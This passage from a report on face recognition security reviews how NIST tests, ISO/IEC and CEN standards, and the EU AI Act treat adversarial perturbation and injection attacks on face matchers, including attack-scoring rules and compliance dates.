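Replacing the matcher afterwards is easier for owners who have kept the original photographs. A police force with 12 million stored photographs could recalculate their embeddings on one processor in about 33 hours. Phones with Face ID discard each face image after calculating its mathematical representation, so users would have to enrol again unless the phone kept the old network until it had collected enough new data.

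The owner also has to set a new match threshold, which takes millions of impostor pairs each time for a false acceptance rate of one in a million. If the system uses a squeezing detector, the owner has to retest its alarm threshold too, because the new network may respond differently to squeezed images.

### What tests and standards cover

NIST's face evaluations are the best-known independent tests of commercial algorithms. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists benchmarks for one-to-one and one-to-many matching, twins and faces in video. It also lists benchmarks for morphs, presentation attacks, age estimation and image quality, which are part of the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE). Tremoço and colleagues note that FATE does not explicitly address adversarial machine learning.

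NIST's test of presentation attacks comes closest to a test of perturbed images. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, measured how well software detects such attacks in ordinary two-dimensional images, without special sensors or actions by the user. In NIST's announcement, Ngan gives the example of a mask that looks like another person's face. A good result in that test is only weak evidence that software can resist slight changes to pixels. NIST also publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which covers terms, attacks and defences but does not test face matchers.

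International standards separate attacks by where they happen. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers anything that an attacker presents to the camera to interfere with the system. This definition includes printed glasses, but it does not by itself require laboratories to test them. The planned ISO/IEC 25456 will cover injection attacks. ISO/IEC's project page still listed it as a working draft in mid-2026, and Biometric Update reports that publication is planned for 2027. A separate project, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, will set rules for testing deepfake detectors.

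The April 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC injection standard defines a modified sample as one that an attacker has altered to impersonate a victim or to hide the original characteristics. Perturbed images fit both parts of this definition, but they are not among the draft's examples, which are replays, edited images, morphs, deepfakes, reenacted faces and synthetic faces. A laboratory must try at least ten types of attack but chooses which ones, so it could include perturbations or leave them out.

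Under the draft, evaluators rate each successful attack by the effort it takes to develop and to repeat. Suppose an expert needs six days to develop a perturbation attack, which a layperson can then repeat in under an hour. Development adds 3 points for time and 5 for expertise, and repetition adds none, for a total of 8. Other criteria, such as secret knowledge of the product, add more. An attack with 40 points or more is rated "high", and a system tested at the middle level, "substantial", can pass even if a high-rated attack fools it. A white-box attack that needs confidential details of the matcher is therefore more likely to be rated too high to count against such a system than one prepared on a public surrogate.

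The draft also requires testing with at least 300 legitimate transactions and recommends that the system reject no more than 15% of them. At that rate, a service with a million legitimate logins a day would reject 150,000 of them. A stricter target would need a larger test, because even if the system rejected none of the 300 transactions, that would show only that its rejection rate is probably below about 1%.

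The European standards body CEN has a specification for detecting injection attacks, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), numbered CEN/TS 18099. It was approved in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), was approved in February 2026. The specification does not cover presentation attacks or injected images that the system rejects for poor quality.

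Vendors have a reason to take these tests because ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for remote identity checks, already requires testing and documented evidence of injection detection, according to Biometric Update. In June 2026 iBeta began offering tests against the CEN specification. Biometric Update reports that the substantial level includes virtual webcams and emulators, and that at the high level testers modify the phone's operating system to replace the video. Both levels test whether an attacker can get a false image into the system, so a vendor that blocks every injection could pass even if its matcher had no resistance to perturbations.

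### What European law requires, and when

The EU AI Act is more explicit about perturbed images than these standards. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their results. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect or respond to attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the law also calls adversarial examples. The article does not name adversarial training, feature squeezing or any other technique, and it sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

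The article covers errors and faults, which could include failures caused by poor light, under its rules on robustness, and deliberate attacks under its rules on cybersecurity. A maker could therefore satisfy one set of rules and not the other. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is intended to inform the standards and benchmarks that will fill in the details. Until those exist, nobody can say exactly how much resistance a face matcher needs.

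The rules do not yet apply. Under a regulation signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Many face recognition systems will remain outside Article 15 even then. The list of high-risk uses excludes systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be. In the European Commission's *Biometrics*, using a security camera image to search for a burglary suspect is high-risk, but unlocking a smartphone or logging in to a bank account is not. A camera that looks for banned fans at a stadium entrance is also not high-risk, because visitors actively step in front of it. Most remote identity checks would seem to fall outside Article 15, the one rule that mentions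 adversarial examples, even though they give an attacker the most control over the image.

Private operators of older systems have to comply only if they significantly change the design after the rules take effect. Retraining the matcher on perturbed images might count as such a change, which would give some owners a reason to delay retraining. Older systems intended for public authorities, such as police forces, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, or sooner if it changes significantly.
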